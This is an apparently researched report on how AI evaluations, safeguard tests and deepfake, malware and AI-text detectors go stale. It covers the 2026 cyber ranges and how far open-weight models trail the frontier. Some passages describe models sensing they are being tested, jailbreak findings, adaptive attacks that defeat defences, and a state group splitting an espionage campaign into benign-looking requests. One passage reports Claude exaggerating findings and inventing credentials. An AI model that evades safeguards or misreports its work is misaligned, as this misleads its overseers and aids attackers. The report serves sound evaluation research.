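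Measurements inside the model are attractive because an evaluator can suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. A large change would be a reason to distrust the original result, but no change would be only mildly reassuring, since the evaluator may have suppressed the wrong signal. The intervention can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues intervened too strongly on some models, general performance suffered, and one model returned empty answers. Outside evaluators often cannot run such experiments, though access is starting to widen. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one example, a six-week pilot at OpenAI.

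## How criminals make detectors and safeguard tests obsolete

A company can test a detector only on fakes or malicious programs that already exist, but its customers will use it on ones that criminals haven't made yet. If the new material looks different, the detector's accuracy on last year's examples overstates its current accuracy. Criminals have good reason to make it look different. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites research in which malware developers often checked early versions of their programs against public detection tools before releasing them.

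Most measurements of decay cannot separate this kind of adaptation from ordinary changes in image generators, language models and software.

### How malware detectors lose accuracy

Researchers have often tested malware detectors by mixing programs from several years and splitting them at random into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so the detector has usually been trained on a relative of each test program, sometimes one that appeared later. In real use, it also has to classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained.

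In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) sorted 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 by date. About 10% of the apps were malicious. They trained three published malware detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each of the next 24 months.

They scored each month with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

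F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To summarise the whole period, they calculated the average area under the performance curve, or AUT. This takes the average of each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results:

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (fₙ₋₁ + fₙ)/2 ] / (n − 1)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the scores in n successive periods. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 over four periods. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, which add up to 1.85. Dividing by 3 gives an AUT of about 0.62. A seller who tested the detector only in the first period would advertise 0.9. AUT does not show whether scores are rising or falling. A detector that scored 0.62 in every period would have the same AUT but would be a much better choice for the fifth period.

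When Pendlebury and colleagues split their apps at random, two of the detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they split the apps by date, the two detectors' area under time (AUT), which summarizes performance over the test period, was only 0.58 and 0.32 over 24 months. The third detector, which used deep learning, reached 0.64. MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three, at up to 0.99, but it decayed fastest. The published ranking was therefore misleading, unlike on ImageNet, where new test images lowered every model's accuracy but hardly changed the ranking.

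MaMaDroid's F1 of 0.99 also came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious, and a high share of malicious apps raises F1. For example, a detector that catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.94 if 90% of the test apps are malicious. If only 10% are malicious, a third of the apps it flags are harmless, and its F1 drops to 0.77.

Regular retraining recovers much of the loss, but someone first has to decide which new apps are malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compared the improvement with the amount of labelling required. In the partial schedules below, people label only the apps the detector is least certain about.

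| Apps labelled each month | Total over two years | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

An average company can label about 80 items a day, according to an estimate cited in the paper. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps takes about nine days of work spread over two years and gives DREBIN more than half of the possible improvement. Labelling all the apps takes 900 days and improves DREBIN little more than labelling 10% does.

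How often a company needs to retrain a detector depends on the threat. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors for the web addresses that some malware generates automatically. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years, so yearly retraining gave only short-lived gains. On the Android benchmark in *LAMDA* (2025), scores fell over the long run but were higher for apps from 2019 to 2022 than for those from 2018. A detector can therefore improve for a while without an update, and a fixed expiry date would be a poor guide to when to retrain.

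### Deepfakes in circulation

Deepfake detectors show a similar gap between published and current accuracy. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from social media and TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. They sorted the real items from the fakes, then compared how detectors performed on this collection and on older academic test sets.

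The table shows AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For each kind of material, the table includes the openly available detector that did best after further training on part of the new collection.

| Material | Open detector | Academic sets | 2024 fakes | 2024 fakes, after further training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
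| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of open detectors fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector whose AUC starts near 1 and falls by 48% is barely better than chance. The individual results they list for video give a fall of about 41% rather than 50%, which is still severe.

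Age explains only part of these falls. People often submitted items because they could not judge them by eye, so the collection's fakes are probably harder to detect than average. The collection also includes background music, many languages and edits to objects other than faces, which the academic sets mostly lacked. Even after further training, audio detectors were 17.94% less accurate on clips with music.

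However, two of the open video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. Further training on the 2024 material narrowed that gap to 5.4%. The commercial audio result needs some caution because the researchers used commercial detectors to help decide which audio clips were fake.

For *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) built a detector with an AUC of over 0.998 on fakes from its own time. Its recall fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from just six months later.

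By 2026, generators could create whole scenes, but many detectors had been trained on videos of altered real faces. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of altered faces. The test set contained 2,420 videos of people speaking in public, made with seven recent generators, and 271 real ones. The two detectors that did best on a 2025 benchmark of altered faces had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92 on that benchmark, but 0.50 and 0.63 on the new videos. No detector scored above 0.70 on them.

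Shykula and colleagues gave the generators descriptions or opening frames of real videos and did not try to evade the detectors, so the fall in the detectors' performance reflects ordinary progress in video generation. A criminal may therefore be able to deceive this kind of detector without studying it.

People struggled with these videos too. In silent five-second clips, volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper describes as near chance. But they called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they did better than guessing. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they would have been right about 64% of the time.

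### Can updated deepfake detectors keep up?

Retraining a detector on newer fakes can improve its performance on generators it wasn't trained on. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on a small set of videos from the generator HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on videos from Grok Imagine 1.0 and from 0.77 to 0.96 on videos from Veo 3.1. Its average AUC across all generators rose from 0.76 to 0.82. But retraining it on videos from another generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average to 0.72. A defender who trains on whatever new fakes are available may therefore end up with a worse detector.

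Older training data can also remain valuable. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) found that a detector trained on FaceForensics++ performed well on test sets from 2019 to 2025. Another detector, trained on a 2025 dataset, did well on similar fakes but poorly on several older collections. Variety in the training data seemed to matter more than its age. The benefit had limits, because all nine detectors in Shykula and colleagues' study were trained on the same 2019 dataset, and three came from the work that had reported the dataset's advantages.

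*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that frequent updates work, although Miyachi and Uys are employed by BitMind, which sells the detector they studied. BitMind updates it through a contest in which some participants earn rewards for producing fakes and others for detecting them. Between the November 2025 and April 2026 versions, the detector's AUC on a fixed test of material from recent generators rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The April version had already trained on other output from those generators, so the result shows that BitMind caught up with them but doesn't show that its detector can recognize fakes from generators it hasn't trained on.

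Miyachi and Uys then tested the April version on material contestants produced more than two months later. It caught 92.3% of 16,068 fake images and 80.0% of 17,039 fake videos. This is encouraging because contestants make the material to fool current detectors. But the test contained no real images or videos, so it did not measure false alarms. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of real items in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection, the detector caught 58.0% of the fake images and 23.6% of the fake videos.

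Updating a detector can also make it less fair. *Time to Fake It* (2026) trained a single detector on 11 deepfake datasets in date order and found that continual training widened the differences in errors between demographic groups. A shortage of examples from some groups did not fully explain these differences. A company that checks only overall accuracy after an update would miss them.

### Machine-written text

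The most detailed evidence for text comes from scientific publishing. Scientists who hide their use of AI are not necessarily criminals, but the people who screen their work face the same problem as a bank or a social network, because they have to judge text from models newer than their detector.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) asked 23 language model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to rewrite 4,000 abstracts that predated ChatGPT's release. They trained detectors to recognise the rewrites and set each detector to wrongly flag about 1% of human-written abstracts.

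Detectors trained on text from a given model version caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites. In practice, text from a new model arrives before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also tested detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these detectors still caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study.

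Text detectors can therefore work well through many releases and then fail almost completely at one. The two severe failures occurred with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessor. Across all 253 pairs of versions, detectors generally transferred less well when the vocabularies were further apart (rank correlation −0.85). A publisher could use a change in vocabulary as an early warning when a new model appears, although two severe failures are not much evidence for setting a precise threshold.

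A model's age is a poor guide to how hard its text is to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no evidence that newer text generators were inherently harder to detect. One of its detectors did better on newer generators, probably because its training data included more text like theirs. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI versions in their study caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by the older GPT-4.

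Publishers therefore need to cover many versions at once. Nakajima and Mizuno compared two ways to do this and also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that some publishers and conferences use.

| Detector | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
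| Pangram | 0.02% | 79.8% |

Suppose Muse-Glimmer rewrote 100 of 1,000 submitted abstracts. The set of 23 detectors would catch about 99 of them but would also flag about 107 written by people, so more than half of the accused authors would be innocent. The single detector would catch about 66 and wrongly accuse about seven authors. Pangram would catch about 20 but would hardly ever accuse anyone wrongly. It caught 93.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, however, so its overall accuracy depends heavily on which models authors use.

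Detector errors already affect which conference submissions get reviewed. Nakajima and Mizuno report that a leading computer science conference used a commercial detector to screen one category of submissions in 2026 and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review.

Changes in human writing can also make a detector less accurate. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) applied a detector to abstracts that people wrote before tools like ChatGPT existed. The detector classified 2.3% of sentences from 2010 as machine-written, but 15.1% of those from 2020. Detectors that adjusted to the text they were screening were more robust. Without such an adjustment, an institution could mistake ordinary changes in style for a rapid spread of AI writing.

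### Why the attacker has the last move

Defenders against fraud and malware must deploy a detector before anyone can attack it. Criminals then see which attempts succeed and adapt, and they keep their advantage until the defenders notice, gather new examples and retrain the detector. State-backed groups can do the same with larger budgets.

A test built from a fixed set of past attacks shows only how well a defence works before criminals adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that language model defences that had passed such tests failed against stronger attackers who tailored their attacks to each defence.

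AI can make this adaptation much cheaper. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the expected cost of the first success is:

expected cost = cost of one attempt / chance of success

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a detector lets through one attempt in 1,000. If each attempt takes $50 of skilled work, a criminal can expect to spend $50,000 to get one through. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $0.05, the expected total falls to $50.

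A bank might protect accounts containing $2,000 with a detector that blocks 99.9% of fraud attempts. If evading the detector costs $50,000, the bank could reasonably rely on that rate because the fraud would lose money. If evasion costs only $50, the fraud would be very profitable, so the same rate would no longer justify relying on the detector, even though it is still accurate.

To bring the expected cost back to $50,000 through better detection alone, the bank would need a detector that lets through only one attempt in a million. To be 95% confident that a detector was that good, evaluators would have to test it on about three million attempts and see none get through.

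The bank could instead make each attempt more expensive. If it closes an account after every ten failed attempts and a new account costs the criminal $20, each attempt costs $2 more. The criminal's expected cost rises from $50 to $2,050, slightly more than the account contains. The calculation also leaves out learning from failed attempts, which will reduce the number of attempts a criminal needs but can also help the bank block later attempts more often.

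Criminal activity is harder to measure than detector performance. Chandra and colleagues cite an industry report in which the number of deepfakes detected in fraud quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Better detection would also raise this number, and it excludes fakes that fooled every check. The increase is consistent with criminals using deepfakes more often, but it doesn't measure how often they succeed or how quickly they adapt.

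### Testing safeguards against people who adapt

Developers of language models face the same problem when they test safeguards against harmful requests. In a fixed test, they send the model a set of known attacks and count how many succeed. This test is cheap to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but a developer can improve the result by blocking just those attacks. In an adaptive test, skilled people have time to study the safeguards and change their approach. This costs more, and the result depends on who the testers are and how long they have.

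Adaptive testers look for "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. A test that measured only whether experts could defeat the safeguards would therefore give the same result for all of these systems.

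The time experts need to jailbreak a model is more informative. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold increase in the time required to find a jailbreak for biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar increase for some models, from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months.

This is good evidence that defenders can make progress against people who adapt. Seven hours of expert work will deter many casual users, even if it does not stop a determined group. Davies attributes the progress to engineering work on safeguards. In his data, a model's general capability explains only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so developers cannot expect greater capability alone to make a model much harder to jailbreak.

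Protection also differs between topics and companies. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A good result for biological requests is therefore weak evidence that the same model would refuse to help with fraud. The UK government's statement on the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that safeguards still vary across companies. Someone who fails with one company's model may succeed with another.

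Expert time measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which may be much greater than the effort needed to use one. If the person who finds it shares it, others can use it without repeating those seven hours of work, until the developer fixes the weakness. Attackers can also find new jailbreaks faster as they gain experience or get better AI tools. To learn how long a safeguard remains effective, evaluators would have to retest the same model months later with the knowledge and tools attackers have by then.

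## How states and freely available models make risk assessments out of date

A risk assessment can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model or its safeguards. An estimate of marginal risk depends partly on what other tools are available, and a rival company or a foreign government can add to those tools at any time.

### How the baseline moves

Marginal risk is the difference between two amounts of expected harm:

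marginal risk = H(other tools and this model) − H(other tools)

A model's marginal risk is the expected harm it adds beyond what people could do with other available tools. Suppose attackers would do $100 million of damage a year with existing tools and $150 million with a new model's help. The model's marginal risk is $50 million a year. If a rival then releases an open-weight model with the same abilities, attackers can do $150 million of damage a year without the first model, so its marginal risk falls to zero. A claim in an earlier risk assessment that only the first model could enable the extra damage would then be wrong.

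A finding that a model adds little risk can also become false. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps and the assessed model can do only one of them, so it adds almost no risk by itself. If a rival then releases a model that can do the other step, attackers can combine the two models to carry out the whole attack.

Risk can also accumulate across releases even when each assessment is accurate. If each of ten new models raises expected harm by 5% from its level just before that model's release, all ten developers can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though total expected harm will have risen by 63%.

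### How long one model was the only one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In one range, "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to an imaginary company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test results published | Model | Completed runs | Average steps |
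|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May results from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version of Mythos Preview had probably improved, because it also completed a second range, which no model had done before. The rise from three completed runs to six could be due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

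Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its cyber abilities. For a few weeks, it was the only model known to complete the range. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics soon pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3 and planned to release it as an open-weight model. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI (2026) reported that completing the range was by then "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

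Whether Kimi K3 had caught up depends on the measure. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can try seven times has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts carry little risk on this range because nobody is defending it. The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its makers deliberately included a route to the goal. If defenders had an independent 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and always stopped an attack they noticed, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through. The newer Mythos Preview's success rate would drop from 60% to about 12%. AISI therefore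 concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

### When forecasts and harder tests fall behind

AISI also estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks. Its approach is similar to METR's for software, but it uses an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months.

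AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one, a difference that matters for planning. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it could not tell whether they were exceptions or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI's tasks were no longer hard enough to settle this. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A model that could reliably do only 80% of such tasks would have a 26% chance of being given six it could do. The results also depend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

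AISI responded by working with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger protections and no planted route. It took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

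Zero Energy was therefore saturated on first use, at least as a test of whether the best models could succeed. It still distinguished them by time and cost, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI described these results as a floor on the models' abilities because bigger budgets or a better harness could improve them. But several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than intended. The developers had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

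The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Still, it advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. An organisation can have good reason to discard an old risk estimate before an accurate new one is available.

### Competing with states for test material

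Real software flaws that nobody has published would make good test items, because a model cannot have read about them, but most public benchmarks use published flaws. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, for example, contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives the model the patch that fixes each one.

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described how hard it is to replace such items. A client had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, with serious unpublished flaws for models to find and exploit. Canal said he would have to buy information about these flaws on a market where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices. At those prices, 41 new flaws would cost about $2 million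 to $4 million.

This account comes only from Canal, who sells evaluations and so has an interest in explaining why they are expensive. He did not describe a particular sale or rival bid. But the conflict he describes is plausible, since secrecy makes a flaw useful both in a test and to a state that wants to break into computers.

An evaluator who buys a flaw and keeps it secret as a test item also leaves the software's users exposed. Reporting it to the maker would protect them, but the fix would soon make the flaw public and end its value as a secret test. A state that buys the same flaw for an attack has little reason to report it, and may use or reveal it at any time.

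One leading AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. Testing it there might be cheaper, but the evaluators would be letting a model look for weaknesses in systems that real people use.

### Attacks divided into harmless-looking requests

Testing whether a model will help with one harmful task at a time can miss an attack made of many ordinary-looking tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It divided the work into small technical requests and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

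Each request could look acceptable by itself. Suppose a filter flags 1% of requests from ordinary security workers and 2% of those from attackers. A single flag is very weak evidence that an account belongs to an attacker. Over 1,000 requests, however, an ordinary account would have about 10 flags and an attacker's about 20. If the developer investigated every account with at least 17 flags, it would catch about 78% of attackers and investigate about 3% of ordinary users, whereas a test of single requests would measure only the 2% flag rate for attackers.

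Attackers can weaken this defence by spreading the work over many accounts. With 50 requests per account, the filter would raise about one flag for each attacker's account and one for every two ordinary accounts, so flag counts would barely distinguish them. The developer would need another way to link the attacker's accounts.

Outside security researchers questioned Anthropic's account of how independently Claude had worked. They also complained that it left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the same attackers. Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details that did not work. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence and gains attention from reports of powerful AI attacks, though it also had to admit that criminals and spies could misuse its product.

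There is better public evidence that single requests are a poor test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an open-weight Chinese model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten longer tasks that required it to build working exploits. The 30 requests alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic could see GTG-1002's requests because the group used its service. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves the developer no record of its requests and can remove the model's safeguards. Restricting a powerful closed model therefore gives defenders time only until an open-weight model catches up.

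In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimate is for the best open-weight model AISI tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models even then.

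AISI warned against applying the estimate to anything except cyber ability, so it can't be used to judge how soon open-weight models will match closed ones in biology. The estimate also doesn't cover whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The lag between open-weight models and the best models can get shorter without the difference in ability getting smaller. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that they can do tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. If progress speeds up and the time horizon doubles every three months, the same lag means they can do tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long.

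Lower prices partly make up for lower ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although on a defended network that many failures would probably attract attention.

By late September, Anthropic thought the extra time gained from its restrictions had run out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described Z.ai's next model as able to build complete cyber exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison of safeguards favours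 their employer's product.

An outside estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 a little further back. On an index from Epoch AI, the model scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, so if Barry counts from the model's release, its score matches closed models from mid-March at the latest, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview without being as good.

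### What American evaluations of Chinese models measure

CAISI's evaluations are the main official measurements of Chinese models. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI uses a formula much like Arena's to combine results from many benchmarks, but it compares models with tasks instead of with each other. A model's chance of success depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. CAISI rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. A 200-point lead means three times the odds of success, so on tasks that Claude solves half the time, DeepSeek should succeed about a quarter of the time.

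| Benchmark | Can developers see the items? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (reasoning) | Mostly not | 63% | 46% |

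DeepSeek did much worse on the hidden tests, as one would expect if it had trained on public benchmarks or similar tasks. But the hidden tests also leave more room for a difference to appear, because both models score near the maximum on the public science and mathematics benchmarks. On the public cyber benchmark, where neither model is near the maximum, Claude leads by 14 points, almost as much as on the hidden tests. CAISI's results therefore show that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made its model look better, but not how much of the difference came from training on the tests.

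CAISI took some precautions against bias. It chose its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics; scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. An evaluator who wanted a rival's model to look weak could have left the prompt out.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. NIST describes an earlier CAISI evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs the centre to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's duties include assessing international competition in AI, and NIST calls the centre a key part of its own efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". PortBench's tasks are unpublished so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks suit American models better.

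Other measurements are somewhat reassuring. CAISI and AISI both placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, although the two institutes work together and are not fully independent. Irregular, a private evaluator, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

The evidence for some individual results is thin. CAISI calculated Kimi K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, but used more benchmarks for the other models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of 41 flaws. Such evaluations can also quickly lose their immediate relevance. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Moonshot AI released Kimi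 K3 eight days after the report, on 16 July.

For capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but marginal risk depends on how much help people can get from the models in practice. A weaker open-weight model that never refuses may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed model with good safeguards and monitoring. Open-weight models can therefore be several months behind in capability and still give criminals as much help as closed ones.

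### Accusations of copying

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model can acquire some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

Distillation could explain why a Chinese model comes closer to American ones on some tests than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it may be why the model is weak at cyber exploits. This could happen if the public versions of American models refuse advanced exploit requests, because a developer copying them would then collect few good answers to train on. But Moonshot AI may also have had less computing power or put less effort into cyber training, and test scores can't show which explanation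 is right.

The accusing companies hold the most important evidence, such as account records and users' questions, but publishing it could expose customers and help copiers avoid detection. The accused companies hold the training data that could confirm or refute the claims, and they have commercial reasons to keep it secret. American developers would also benefit from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, while Chinese developers would benefit from appearing to have progressed independently.

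How long a risk assessment should last depends partly on how open-weight models get their abilities. If they get them mainly by copying closed models, restricting access to a new closed model could lengthen the time open-weight models take to match it, and an assessment that assumed only several months to prepare might be too cautious. If their developers can reach the same abilities independently, the restriction would do little to delay them.

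## How test-makers prolong or replace a test, and what it costs

The makers of a worn-out test can add new items, hide the items, check them more openly, or give up on fixed items and study a developer's own data. Each response addresses only some of the ways a score loses its value, and most of them get more expensive as models improve.

### Dated items

Ganhotra describes LiveCodeBench as collecting coding problems in time-stamped windows. An evaluator can limit scoring to problems that appeared after a model's training data ended, which should keep the model from reproducing memorized answers. LiveBench also relies on a supply of new questions.

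Recently dated material is not always new, as *BenchChecker* showed with supposedly new code projects. Using recent questions also doesn't prevent training on the test task, since this month's contest problems look much like last year's. The leaders' scores can still bunch together on fresh questions, as they did on LiveBench.

Using only recent problems makes scores less precise. If a benchmark adds 50 problems a month and an evaluator tests a model three months after its training data ended, only 150 problems qualify. A score near 50% then has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 problems. Comparing two models fairly requires problems newer than both models' training data, which may leave even fewer.

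The new problems may also be harder or easier than the old ones. Test-makers can check this by running an older model, whose training data predates both sets, on each of them. If it scores 40% on last year's problems and 30% on this year's, the new ones are harder, and a similar fall in a recent model's score does not necessarily mean that it had memorised anything. This check works only while someone keeps the older model available.

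### Hidden, rotating and larger sets

Keeping a test set private protects its answers for longer, but few private sets are completely private. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the items to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to keep them. Akhtar and colleagues studied only four private sets, so it is still unclear whether private sets saturate more slowly than public ones.

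Rotating items limits how long each one stays exposed. A benchmark with 400 secret items could retire 100 each year and publish them. Outsiders could then check the retired items for faults, while the remaining 300 would link one year's scores to the next. In Truong and colleagues' formula, raising the turnover of the task mix from 1% to 10% per round cuts the term for long-run misalignment from 0.5 to 0.09 if evaluators reveal ten of 1,000 tasks per round. But the makers would have to write 100 new items every year that are hard enough for that year's models.

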